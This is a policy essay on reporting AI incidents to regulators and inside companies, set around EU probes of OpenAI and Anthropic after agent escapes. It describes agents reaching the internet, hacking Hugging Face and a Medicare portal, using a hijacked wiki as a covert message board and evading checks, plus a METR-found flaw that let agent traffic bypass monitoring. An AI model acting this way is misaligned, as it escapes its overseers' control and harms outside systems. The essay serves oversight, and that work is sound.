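The Commission rejects the defence where a test goes wrong outside the lab. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that one official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, disagree. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports their argument that current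 rules do not cover research, testing or development. Their reading is more persuasive because it goes against their own interest in stronger law.

People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the breaches could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). The Commission could then act without first proving that a reportable incident had occurred, but the reporting question would remain open for later developers.

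At the end of July, European Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them of their incidents before the public heard, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI went public a day after tracing the attack to its agents, so it must have notified the Commission within about a day of the tracing. That would meet the Code's five-day limit if the limit ran from the tracing.

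Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, relays a Euronews story that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, and that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and then sent requests for information. This falls well short of a formal finding that OpenAI's incident report broke Article 55. It is also unclear whether the July notice was a report under Article 55 or a courtesy call. The difference matters to a central body because a notice with too little detail might break a rule if it was a statutory report, but not if it was a courtesy.

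The requests have legal force. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each must state its purpose and a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers fall short, the AI Office can evaluate the model. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had filed incident reports, but Brussels lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

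Bloomberg's unnamed sources expect formal proceedings against both companies, though possibly not until January. The Commission says it has "only sent requests for information" and is assessing the replies.

### How wide the definition should be

The first argument for a narrow definition is that a company facing a fine of $1 million per violation needs to know which events it must report, and deaths are easier to recognise than signs of danger. DLA Piper reports that industry has broadly criticised the EU definition for its vague terms, even though most of that definition concerns actual harm. A definition that covered "unexpected" or "concerning" behaviour would be even vaguer.

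Regulators also have limited time. The AI Office has about 125 staff for all its work, and Benifei says this is nowhere near enough. If each of OpenAI's 100-odd notices to outside organisations had also required a report with a root-cause analysis, staff might have taken a long time to get to the important reports.

A wide definition may also discourage companies from looking for incidents. A developer that searches its old test records has to report any qualifying incidents it finds, which it can avoid by not searching. Arnold and Llerena note that even without a duty to report, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones.

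The main argument for a wider definition is that a regulator would probably hear about 50 deaths without a company's report. Reports are most useful for events that nobody outside the company can see, and existing state laws exclude most of these. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report information that is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of risk. They would include security failures, unexpected behaviour, and signs of advanced capability in fields such as biology and hacking. Companies would have to report model theft and loss of control even if nobody was harmed.

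The German wiki case shows a gap in the current reporting deadlines. OpenAI's agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months in 2026 and wrote about 18,000 posts there to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission. The Next Web, in *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, points out that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so the Code has no obvious deadline for such a case. The Commission would not say when it received the report, which makes it impossible to judge whether OpenAI filed "without undue delay".

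OpenAI has asked for a broader law. In August it proposed that SB 53 require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Hugging Face attack easily fits that wording. The wiki probably does not, since nobody has described any confidential information there. The proposal, as quoted, also concerns monitoring for serious incidents, which is different from reporting them.

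Most of the arguments for narrow reporting requirements are objections to long reports on short deadlines. In response, Arnold and Llerena propose requiring only a light report for a wide class of events and reserving the burdensome disclosures for the narrow categories in today's laws. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports, with anonymous and aggregated data where that suffices. In an emergency, the company could send a simple notice and write the rest afterwards. EU rules already include parts of this approach. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, and the Commission's template for general-purpose models states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

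This seems the better arrangement, although it does not remove the incentive to avoid looking. Only a minimum standard for monitoring would do that, which is why OpenAI's proposal is useful. Somebody also needs the power to adjust the categories, since an event that is alarming in 2026 may be routine by 2028. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have limited rulemaking authority for this purpose.

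Legislation proposed in Congress and in Australia could change the thresholds. Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November 2026 that no US federal law clearly required companies to report such breakouts.

### Whose knowledge starts the clock

Two laws that both allow 72 hours can produce very different reporting chains, because the clock may start at different moments. As before, t₁ is when somebody first recognises an incident. Let t_d be when the company formally decides that it has one, and let D be the legal time limit. If the clock starts when an employee recognises the incident, the report is due at t₁ + D. If it starts only when the company decides, the report is due at t_d + D, and there is no limit on the time between t₁ and t_d.

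If the deadline for telling the regulator runs from when an employee learns of an incident, the company has a strong reason to require staff to report incidents and forward reports, because internal delay uses up its own time. If the deadline starts only when the company reaches a decision about the incident, internal delay doesn't reduce the time it has to report. The company may even benefit from the delay, because it gains time to prepare its lawyers and its press statement.

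American medical device law comes close to starting the clock when any employee learns of an event. Under the federal definition of "become aware" (21 CFR 803.3), a manufacturer becomes aware of an ordinary reportable event when any of its employees does, and it then has 30 calendar days to report. For events that need urgent remedial action to protect public health, the limit is five working days, but the manufacturer becomes aware only when a manager of regulatory, scientific or technical staff does, or someone whose job includes collecting or reporting adverse events. A hospital becomes aware when its medical personnel do.

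This rule would be hard to copy into AI law. A device company's employee who hears that a pump failed and a patient died can tell that the event is probably reportable, but the engineer who has seen only one line of a log can't. Starting the deadline when an employee learns of an event is fair only if the law also defines incidents by facts that an employee can observe, such as an agent reaching an outside system without instructions. Otherwise companies will miss deadlines because they didn't realize an event was reportable, and they will respond by reporting everything to regulators.

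The AI laws fall between these two clocks. New York's "reasonable belief" standard prevents a company from waiting for certainty, but someone must still hold the belief. California's "discovery" standard leaves open whose discovery counts. American courts usually treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their duties, which favours the earlier date. But a company can argue that an employee who saw odd network traffic discovered only the traffic, and that nobody discovered a critical safety incident until someone put the facts together.

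The OpenAI incidents show how much a reporting deadline depends on what counts as discovery. Staff saw agents reaching the open internet in late May, and Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* dates the start of the Hugging Face attack to 9 July. The earlier escape might have been a critical safety incident in its own right, if a court accepted that it showed increased catastrophic risk. In that case, if the employees' knowledge counted as discovery, California's 15-day deadline would have passed by the middle of June, more than three weeks before the attack. If discovery required someone to piece together everything that had happened, no report would have been due until after 20 July.

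### The ignition switch

The General Motors ignition switch case shows what can happen when a reporting deadline runs from the company's own decision. The US vehicle defect rule (49 CFR 573.6) gives a manufacturer five working days to notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration once a defect "has been determined to be safety related". The switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other GM cars could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. GM staff were dealing with complaints about stalling by 2005.

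A GM committee ordered a recall on Friday 31 January 2014, and the company notified the regulator on Friday 7 February. That was the last day allowed, if the deadline is counted from the committee's decision.

The regulator's long-standing position is that a manufacturer's duty to report begins when it should have determined that a defect existed, so a company cannot postpone the deadline by postponing the decision. In a consent order in May 2014, GM admitted that it had given notice too late and agreed to pay $35 million, then the maximum penalty. In 2015 it agreed to forfeit $900 million in a settlement with federal prosecutors, who found that some of its personnel had understood by the spring of 2012 that the defect could stop airbags from deploying. GM's compensation fund accepted 124 claims for deaths. The regulator can usually apply this standard only years later, once investigators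 have reconstructed who knew what.

The internal inquiry that GM commissioned from Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, traced much of the delay to how engineers classified the problem. They treated the stalls as an inconvenience to customers because they did not understand that the airbags also lost power, and people in other departments had the information that would have corrected them. Staff at an AI developer could easily make the same mistake. If a team files an agent's escape as a "sandbox bug", it will probably not ask whether the escape is reportable, and the lawyers who could ask may never hear of it.

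A cautious company should therefore assume that the time limit starts when the first employee has the facts. In the invented case, the engineer saw the stray connection at ten on Tuesday morning, so New York's 72 hours would end at ten on Friday morning. Her message must get past her supervisor by two that Tuesday afternoon, which leaves the central body 68 hours, or 20 if someone's life may be in danger. If the supervisor keeps the message until ten on Friday, the central body will have no time left.

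## Setting the threshold for staff reports

Staff should have to report far more than the law requires the company to report, because the first person to see an incident rarely has the facts needed to apply the legal tests. The engineer in the invented case could not tell from one line in a log whether there was "materially increased catastrophic risk".

California has had to apply its law without all the facts. Three weeks after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents, an official at the state's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The evidence that the agents had evaded OpenAI's automated checks came out only later that month. If the state reached its view before an important fact came out, engineers should not be expected to apply the same test in a few hours.

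Another organisation often holds the missing facts. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) calls this "detection asymmetry". A developer may detect the theft of its model's weights but not see what the thief does with them, while the people harmed cannot see where the harm came from. The paper is about what companies should tell governments, but its argument applies even more strongly to an engineer, who sees only a small part of what her company sees.

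They also leave intent out of their criteria, because people can rarely determine it during triage. A staff rule should do the same and apply whether or not an attacker prompted the agent.

Legal definitions also change. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* reports that an earlier version of New York's law tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, before legislators adopted California's definition. A company that copied each statute into its staff rules would have to retrain everyone after each amendment. With one low internal threshold, only the central body would need to track the changes.

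### From hazard to harm

Wei and Heim divide the route to harm into four stages. The first is a hazard, a capability or condition that enables a system to cause harm, such as an agent's skill at breaking into servers. The hazard becomes a situation when it is in an environment where it could cause harm, such as when the agent runs in a sandbox with a gap in its firewall. The last two stages are near misses and harm events, and some circumstance beyond the system's control usually determines which one occurs.

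Mandatory reporting in other industries generally applies to events that cause serious harm. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that requires companies to report near misses, although *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes near-miss coverage in its criteria for assessing reporting arrangements.

A central body that receives only reports of harm has little to learn from. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harm events. These ratios may not hold for AI, and near misses are a guide to disasters only if both have the same causes. The causes were probably the same in OpenAI's case, since the agents that staff saw reaching the internet in May were already using the kind of message board that later helped them attack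 Hugging Face.

GovAI wants reporting laws to cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It argues that voluntary investigations of the recent breakouts produced concrete safety lessons, and that future failures could be just as informative yet not trigger a duty to report. This argument is stronger for a company's own rules, because an internal report takes a few minutes and does not take up a regulator's time.

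Unreleased models may also be more dangerous. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that internal models often have access to training infrastructure, security controls and model weights, and that staff may use versions without the usual safety filters. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A reporting duty that began at release would have missed anything that went wrong in those weeks.

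Staff should probably have to report near misses and anything more serious, as well as safeguard failures. Hazards are too common to include, since every frontier model has some dangerous skills. The central body still needs to know about them, but evaluation teams measure capabilities anyway and can send it their results on a schedule. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement under which developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share information about "capabilities of concern", along with vulnerabilities and threats.

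### Three forms of trigger

A closed list names the only events that staff must report. It is quick to apply, and two engineers who see the same event should agree on whether to report it. International health rules include such a list, which requires a country to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues include a similar list in their framework, covering help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights and loss of the developer's control.

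They then applied the framework to ten documented incidents. The list missed the sexualised images that people made with the Grok image generator, about 6,700 an hour at the peak. The framework caught them only at a later step, which groups related events and judges their combined severity. A closed list of single events will miss harm that accumulates and anything its drafters did not foresee.

People can also exploit loopholes in a list of reportable incidents. Wei and Heim describe American state laws that exempted encrypted data from the duty to notify people of a breach. Companies did not report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

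The second trigger is reasonable suspicion, under which staff report whatever a reasonable person in their position would suspect to be an incident. This covers new kinds of event, but it misses events that observers explain away or get used to. An engineer who mistakes a stray connection for a bug has no suspicion to report, and someone who sees agents using an improvised message board every day may stop finding it odd.

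Vague standards are also hard to enforce. When American rules on vehicle defects were unclear about which documents carmakers had to hand over, some manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety. One later issued a recall for the problem investigators had identified. An engineer has less to gain from denying a problem than a carmaker does, but a team late with a release could easily persuade itself that an anomaly is harmless.

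A list with a catch-all combines the two. Staff must report listed events whether or not they find them suspicious, and must report anything else that they reasonably suspect. This approach still misses new kinds of events that nobody finds suspicious, and some staff will treat the list as complete and ignore the catch-all. Even then it works as well as a closed list, so it is the best of the three. The central body can also add events to the list if staff keep reporting them under the catch-all.

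None of these triggers works for harm that isn't tied to a distinct event. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. An employee reviewing an overnight log will not detect this pattern. Gomez and colleagues suggest tracking the rate of such harm and escalating when it exceeds a set tolerance, as financial firms do with fraud losses.

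### A specimen list

A frontier developer's list might look like the one below. The left column describes what an observer can see, and the right column rules out common reasons for not reporting it.

| Report it if | Even if |
|---|---|
| An agent acts outside the scope of its task or permissions | The action failed or did no damage |
| An agent contacts an outside system that the plan for the run does not allow | A firewall blocked the connection, or it looks like a configuration error |
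| An agent gets around an access control, or obtains a password or key that nobody gave it | It never used the access |
| Agents communicate through a channel that nobody set up for them | The messages look harmless |
| A monitor or log stops working, or a person or agent disables or alters it | It started working again by itself |
| A person or agent views, copies or changes model weights without authorisation | The weights stayed on the company's network |
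| A model seems to hide its actions, underperform deliberately in a test or tamper with another model's training | The only evidence is one line of its written reasoning |
| Somebody uses a model without safety filters for unapproved work | That person has approval for other work |
| A released model gives substantial help with a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon | Nobody knows whether the user acted on it |
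| A user appears to be planning serious violence | The model refused to help |
| An outsider says that one of the company's models entered their systems or hurt someone | Nobody can confirm it yet |
| Anything else happens that a reasonable colleague would suspect to be an incident | It fits none of the lines above |

The first two lines depend on a written plan for each run that lists what the agent may do and which systems it may contact, because otherwise nobody can tell what is out of scope. The plan also means that staff who test models for bad behaviour don't have to report the behaviour they set out to provoke.

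The line about violence goes beyond AI incidents in the strict sense. Gomez and colleagues examined ten cases, including an allegation that OpenAI did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. They excluded the case under their framework because the AI had not helped to cause the attack. That may be right for international coordination, but a company would still want its central body to learn of such a user in time to call the police.

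The late-May sighting at OpenAI matches at least two lines, since the agents were using an unauthorised message board and had reached the internet. The Medicare breach shows why the list needs a separate line about access controls. The agent was researching medical spending, so visiting a portal of medical statistics may have been within its plan, but breaking into it was not. The internal outage on 4 July is harder to match, because staff who did not know that agents had caused it could have reported it only under the catch-all. The list draws on these incidents, so the fact that it covers them is little evidence that it would cover new kinds of incident.

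### Who acts on an automated alert

An alert from monitoring software needs a named person to act on it. Under the simplest rule, whoever is on call for the monitor has the same duty to report as someone who saw the event directly, starting when the alert arrives. If that person does not acknowledge the alert within a set time, perhaps 15 minutes, the software should send the alert straight to the central body. The team running the model can explain what it thinks happened but should not be able to close the alert, because it has an interest in finishing its test.

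The person on call has to decide whether the run should stop and whether the alert matches the list. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff decided only whether the run should stop.

OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents assigns each alert a category and severity within 30 minutes of a session ending, according to IT Brief UK. LLMBase's *OpenAI coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment* reports about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts over the monitoring period and adds that the monitor flagged every interaction employees had reported themselves. This is encouraging, but it doesn't account for incidents that both employees and the monitor missed.

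### How many false alarms to accept

Suppose that staff at a developer see 10,000 unusual events a year, of which 20 are legally reportable. Under a strict threshold, staff report 60% of the reportable events and 1% of the other 9,980. Under a low threshold, they report 95% and 10%. (All of these figures are invented.)

| | Strict threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable events that reach the central body | 12 | 19 |
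| False alarms | about 100 | 998 |
| Total reports | about 112 | 1,017 |
| Share of reports that are reportable | 11% | 2% |

The low threshold catches seven more incidents than the higher one but produces 898 more false alarms, or about 128 for each extra incident. Even though 98% of its reports are false alarms, the low threshold is worthwhile if missing a reportable incident is worse than dealing with 128 false alarms.

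If each false alarm takes an hour of staff time at $200 an hour, 128 of them cost about $26,000. Avoiding a 3% chance of California's maximum fine of $1 million would justify that expense, even before counting any harm to outsiders. Some of the false alarms will also be near misses, which the company should want to hear about.

A strict threshold would make sense if each report needed a full day's investigation, because the extra false alarms from a looser one would occupy about four people all year. It would also make sense if reportable incidents were much rarer. With two a year instead of 20, a looser threshold would produce nearly 1,300 extra false alarms for each additional incident it caught.

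The right threshold also depends on the central body's capacity. If a looser threshold brought in so many reports that staff overlooked more than 37% of the genuine ones, they would identify fewer incidents than the 12 they would find under a strict threshold, assuming they overlooked none there. A company that cannot staff its central body adequately may therefore be better off with a strict threshold, though a frontier developer can surely afford the staff.

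A real company will not know its percentages at first. If it starts with a low threshold, it can count the false alarms under each line of the list and tighten the lines that produce only false alarms. If it starts with a high one, the eight incidents that staff did not report will be missing from its records, and it will have no obvious reason to think the threshold is too high.

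## Writing the duty to report and the duty to forward

A working rule needs more than a list of reportable events. Staff also need to know whether the rule covers them, how sure they must be before reporting, whom to tell, how quickly, and when they have done enough. Anyone who receives a report needs instructions too.

Three existing rules settle these points differently. The US Department of Defense's Directive 2311.01 sends reports of suspected violations of the law of war up the chain of command. VanLandingham (2022), in *Directive 2311.01 on the Law of War Program (U.S. Dept. Defense)*, traces the directive to 1974, when the department was reacting to atrocities by American troops in Vietnam. Pennsylvania's child protection law sends reports straight to the state. The conduct rule for securities lawyers, 17 CFR Part 205, keeps reports inside the company at first but requires the lawyer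 to report to someone more senior if the response is inadequate. Congress ordered that rule in 2002, after the collapse of Enron.

### Who must report, and on what knowledge

The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Provisions and Responsibilities for Reporting Suspected Child Abuse* lists sixteen groups of people who must report, from doctors and teachers to foster parents and independent contractors. A company doesn't need such a list, since it can bind everyone who works for it, including executives. Its rule should still mention lawyers explicitly, because they are the most likely to cite confidentiality as a reason not to report. Under Part 205, a lawyer who tells the client's own officers about evidence of wrongdoing has not revealed any client confidence.

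Pennsylvania requires a report when the reporter has "reasonable cause to suspect" child abuse. The reporter does not have to meet the child or identify the abuser, and hearsay counts if somebody says specifically that an identifiable child is a victim. Counting hearsay matters at an AI developer because an engineer may well hear over lunch that another team saw an agent misbehave.

The text published by the Securities and Exchange Commission (2012) sets a much higher trigger for lawyers. A lawyer must report credible evidence if it would be unreasonable for a prudent and competent lawyer not to conclude that a violation is reasonably likely. So if competent lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a violation is likely, nobody has to report. The engineer with one odd line in a log would have had to report it under Pennsylvania's wording but not under this one.

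The 2006 version of the military directive defined a reportable incident as a "possible, suspected, or alleged violation", according to the DoD Office of Inspector General. Under the 2020 version, an incident becomes reportable when a unit commander or other responsible official determines, on credible information, that it potentially involves a violation. The official only has to find that the information merits further review, not that a violation occurred. This threshold is low, but someone in the middle of the chain now has to apply it before the report goes up.

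The change also left commands working from different texts. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that Africa Command's policy still used an outdated definition, and that the command might therefore not learn of all allegations or be able to forward them. A company can avoid this by keeping one text of the rule and having team handbooks link to it instead of copying it.

### The supervisor or the central body

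The most important drafting choice is who receives the first report. The engineer can tell her supervisor, who forwards the report, or she can tell the central body and let her supervisor know. Telling the supervisor first has advantages, because she knows him, he can stop the run immediately, and he may know of a harmless explanation. Reporting directly to the central body removes a delay and a point at which the report could disappear.

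Pennsylvania has tried both. Until the end of 2014, school or hospital staff who suspected abuse had to notify the person in charge, who then took on the legal duty to report it to the state. In 2001 Mike McQueary, a graduate assistant at Penn State, saw Jerry Sandusky, a former assistant football coach, abusing a boy. He told the head coach, who told the athletic director, and the news reached the university's president, Graham Spanier, but nobody told the state. Spanier has said that his subordinates described the incident as horseplay. Sandusky remained free until 2011, and a jury convicted him on 45 counts the following year.

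A state task force then recommended that whoever discovers abuse should report it immediately to ChildLine, the state hotline. WESA's *Child Abuse Task Force Calls for Sweeping Changes* (2012) quotes Jason Kutulakis, a task force member, as saying that this "builds in redundancy". The legislature agreed, and staff now report to the state first and notify the person in charge immediately afterwards. That person no longer has to "assume the responsibility" for reporting, but must help the institution cooperate with the investigation. PCAR, a Pennsylvania organisation that works against sexual violence, advises reporters to skip the notice to the person in charge if that person is the suspected abuser. An AI developer needs the same exception for an engineer whose supervisor switched off the monitor.

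Kutulakis's word "redundancy" overstates what the reform did. The statute still requires no more than one report from each institution, so the reform mostly replaced a weak reporting route with a better one. A second witness who believes a colleague has already called the hotline may still say nothing.

Direct reporting also sends more work to the centre. Pennsylvania's auditor general found in 2016 that ChildLine had left tens of thousands of calls unanswered the year before. The state had widened the definition of abuse and the list of reporters at the same time, so direct reporting was only partly responsible. A company has far fewer potential reporters than a state, but it would be unwise to adopt direct reporting without staff to read the reports.

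### What three links lose

Suppose news of an incident must pass through an engineer, her supervisor and their department head, and each passes on 90% of the incidents they learn about. The central body then receives 0.9³, or about 73%, of the incidents that engineers notice. For the central body to receive 95%, each person would have to pass on more than 98%, which would be difficult for busy people.

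If the engineer reports directly to the central office, and is as willing to do that as to tell her supervisor, the figure is 90%. She may be less willing, since writing to a central office feels more serious than talking to her supervisor. But direct reporting still gets more reports through unless it deters about a fifth of the people who would have told a supervisor. In a company with only one link between the engineer and the central office, the chain delivers 81%, so deterring a tenth would be enough to cancel the benefit.

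The average can also hide the worst losses. Suppose that at each link people pass on 99% of the reports that are harmless to them but only 54% of those that embarrass them, and that four in five reports are initially harmless. The average at the first link is still 90%. After three links, 97% of the harmless reports have arrived but only 16% of the embarrassing ones. In total, 81% of reports arrive, compared with 73% if every report had a 90% chance at each link, yet the chain has lost most of the reports that somebody had a reason to hide.

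### The evening before the Challenger launch

NASA reviewed each space shuttle launch at four levels. Contractors, at Level IV, certified their equipment to project managers at Level III. The project managers reported to Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager at Level II, and the senior officials at Level I were above him.

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol learned how cold it would be for Challenger's launch the next morning. They feared that the rubber O-rings in the joints of its booster rockets would not seal. They met at about 2.30pm, and by 5.45pm they were on a conference call with managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, a Level III organisation. Thiokol explained its concerns and said it thought the launch should be delayed. Someone on the call also recommended telling Aldrich.

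Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, understood Thiokol to be asking for a delay. He telephoned his superior, Stanley Reinartz, and advised him to alert Aldrich. Reinartz had also been on the call with Thiokol but had heard only "some questions and issues which required looking into". He discussed the matter with Marshall's director and did not tell Aldrich. He later confirmed to a member of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he was the person who had decided not to escalate it to Level II.

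Later that evening Thiokol's managers withdrew their recommendation against launching, although their engineers still opposed the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight and all seven people on board died.

The Presidential Commission thought it highly unlikely that the people who approved the launch would have done so if they had known all the facts. These included years of O-ring problems and another contractor's concern about ice on the launch pad, so a single call to Aldrich might not have been enough, but it would have taken Reinartz only a few minutes. At a 2pm meeting that day, NASA's mission management team had asked its members to call if any problems arose. Because this was a request and not a rule, Reinartz could decide for himself whether the engineers' objection was a problem worth a call.

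The case is an imperfect match for incident reporting because the engineers were objecting to a decision before any accident had happened. But the same managers had also failed to pass on news of actual damage. Marshall's booster manager placed a restriction on launches in July 1985 after finding erosion in a joint, then waived it for six flights in a row. Neither Aldrich nor the head of Level I knew about the restriction or the waivers. The commission found that Marshall tended to contain serious problems and "resolve them internally rather than communicate them forward" (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

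### Why people in the middle soften bad news

Two classic studies of bureaucracy suggest that this problem was not confined to one NASA centre. Econlib's *Inside Leviathan* summarises the economist Gordon Tullock's view that organisations without profits or prices have no clear measure of performance, so supervisors promote people partly for flattery and popularity, and employees try to please them. Anthony Downs made a similar point in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). An official's promotion and pay depend on superiors, according to the student notes in Wikisum's *Downs*, and Downs argued that officials therefore exaggerate news that reflects well on them and play down the rest. The next person up then softens an already milder message. Once an account of child abuse has become "horseplay", the person at the top may honestly see little to report.

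Tullock's argument can apply to AI developers even though they have prices and profits, because sales figures reflect a delayed release but not an incident that a supervisor helped prevent. An honest supervisor can therefore still lean towards the explanation that keeps the release on schedule. His team often wants the same thing, which makes it less likely that anyone will bypass him.

Reinartz and Lovingood are a useful check on this theory. They worked in the same office and heard the same words, but only one of them took those words as a request for delay. Incentives alone don't easily explain that difference. Honest misunderstanding can also soften a message, which is a good reason to forward the first person's own words instead of a summary.

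### Forwarding without judging

The supervisor must forward the engineer's report unaltered within a fixed time and keep any comments separate. He may act on the report immediately, for example by stopping the run, but he may not delay forwarding it to wait for more facts, ask the engineer to reword it, or persuade her to withdraw it.

The duty should apply however a supervisor hears of an incident. Part 205 defines reporting as making something known directly, in person, by telephone or in writing. If a company counted only written reports, a supervisor could keep an incident unreported by saying "let's not put this in an email yet". The duty should also apply when the engineer reports to the wrong person. The 2006 military directive required officials outside the usual chain to accept reports anyway and forward them immediately. The rule alone was not enough, however, since the DoD Office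 of Inspector General later recommended that Central Command develop procedures for passing incidents on promptly "regardless of reporting channel".

The main objection is that supervisors filter out many false alarms, often with good judgement, and the central body will waste time without them. In the invented example with a low reporting threshold, the central body received 1,017 reports a year, of which 19 were legally reportable. If supervisors discarded 80% of the false alarms and mistakenly discarded 10% of the reportable incidents, they would save the central body about 800 hours a year, worth $160,000 at $200 an hour, but it would miss about two reportable incidents.

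That is a saving of roughly $84,000 for each incident lost. An 8.4% chance of a $1 million fine in California would cancel it out. Filtering would make sense if supervisors almost never discarded a real incident, but nobody could know this without checking what they had discarded.

Supervisors' comments keep most of the benefit of filtering, because the central body can check the supervisor's explanation first. If this cuts the time spent on each of those 800 false alarms from an hour to 15 minutes, it saves 600 of the 800 hours, and no report disappears. But a confident comment may prejudice the reader, and then the supervisor is still filtering, only less visibly. The central body should therefore read the engineer's report before the supervisor's comment, and should occasionally investigate reports that supervisors have explained away.

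A second objection is that supervisors who must forward everything will stop reading what they forward. This matters if the run needs stopping. It would be sensible to make supervisors responsible for dealing with any immediate danger as well as for forwarding, so that they have a reason to read the messages.

### Confirming receipt and ending the duty

People can easily believe that they have told everyone about a problem when they haven't. When a member of the commission asked Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at Marshall, whom he had told about the O-ring problem, he said, "Everyone, sir." The commission found that the problem never came up in the readiness review for Challenger.

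The central body should therefore confirm receipt to the first reporter as well as to the last person who forwarded the report. If she hears nothing by a set time, the report may have stalled, and she can send it directly. In the three-link chain, the supervisor and department head together lose 19% of what the engineer reports. If engineers resend the report directly in four out of five of these cases, the share of incidents that reaches the centre rises from 73% to 87%. Most of the remaining loss comes from incidents that engineers never reported, which receipts cannot recover.

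How much more the engineer should have to do is a harder question, and Part 205 contains three possible answers:

- A junior lawyer has done enough once she tells her supervising lawyer, who takes over the duty. If she reasonably believes that he has failed to comply, she may go past him, but she doesn't have to.
- Other lawyers report "forthwith" to the chief legal officer, or to both that officer and the chief executive. The chief legal officer must look into the matter and tell the lawyer the outcome. Unless the lawyer reasonably believes that the response is appropriate and came within a reasonable time, she must take the evidence to the board's audit committee or to other independent directors. She may go to them first if she reasonably believes that telling the executives would be futile.
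- If the company already has a special committee of directors for such reports, a lawyer can report to it and stop there, with no duty to assess the response.

The junior lawyer's version has an obvious flaw, because she complies with the rule even if her supervisor does nothing and she chooses not to go past him. The evidence then goes no further. McQueary was in much the same position at Penn State.

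The duty to go higher is stronger, but it assumes that the reporter can judge the answer. According to the Corporate Counsel Business Journal, an answer is plainly inadequate if it merely asserts no cause for concern and shows no sign that anybody looked. But the journal also gives the example of a patent litigator who would struggle to judge a technical explanation of why some transactions did not belong in the company's accounts. An engineer would have the same trouble with a lawyer's explanation of "materially increased catastrophic risk", though she could tell whether the central body had got its facts wrong about the log.

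An AI developer would probably do best to end the engineer's duty when the central body confirms receipt of her report, and to give her the right to go higher if its answer seems wrong. The central body should tell her what it decided and why, as the chief legal officer must under Part 205. If she had a duty to judge every answer, she might face discipline for misjudging a legal question outside her field, which would give her a good reason not to report.

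"Immediately" and "forthwith" are also too open to dispute when the company may have only 24 hours to notify a regulator. A limit in hours is easier to follow and to check. An engineer could send a few lines within the hour and the details later, much as a person in Pennsylvania who reports by telephone has 48 hours to send the written form.

### Contractors and outside testers

Thiokol was a NASA contractor, so its engineers' objection had to get past Thiokol's managers, who had a customer to please, before it reached NASA's. An AI developer that lets a contractor's staff report only through the contractor's management adds at least one link to the reporting chain, and those managers may fear losing the contract.

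A company's staff handbook does not bind another company's employees, so the duty has to go into the contract, as it does in military procurement. A rule in the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* requires contractor personnel who deploy abroad with US forces to receive training in the law of war and to report any violations to "the appropriate authorities". A developer's contract could copy the training requirement, but it should give the central body's address instead of a vague destination. It should also require the contractor to put the same duty in its subcontracts and to keep logs and timestamps.

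Outside safety evaluators need slightly different terms because their value depends on their independence. In March 2026, METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes one flaw METR found, which let someone relabel an agent's traffic by changing a single setting, so that it bypassed monitoring entirely. Another flaw had left some agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours. But METR's public account describes no formal procedure for escalating a finding if Anthropic had refused to act. An evaluator's contract should include one in case a company is less cooperative than Anthropic was.

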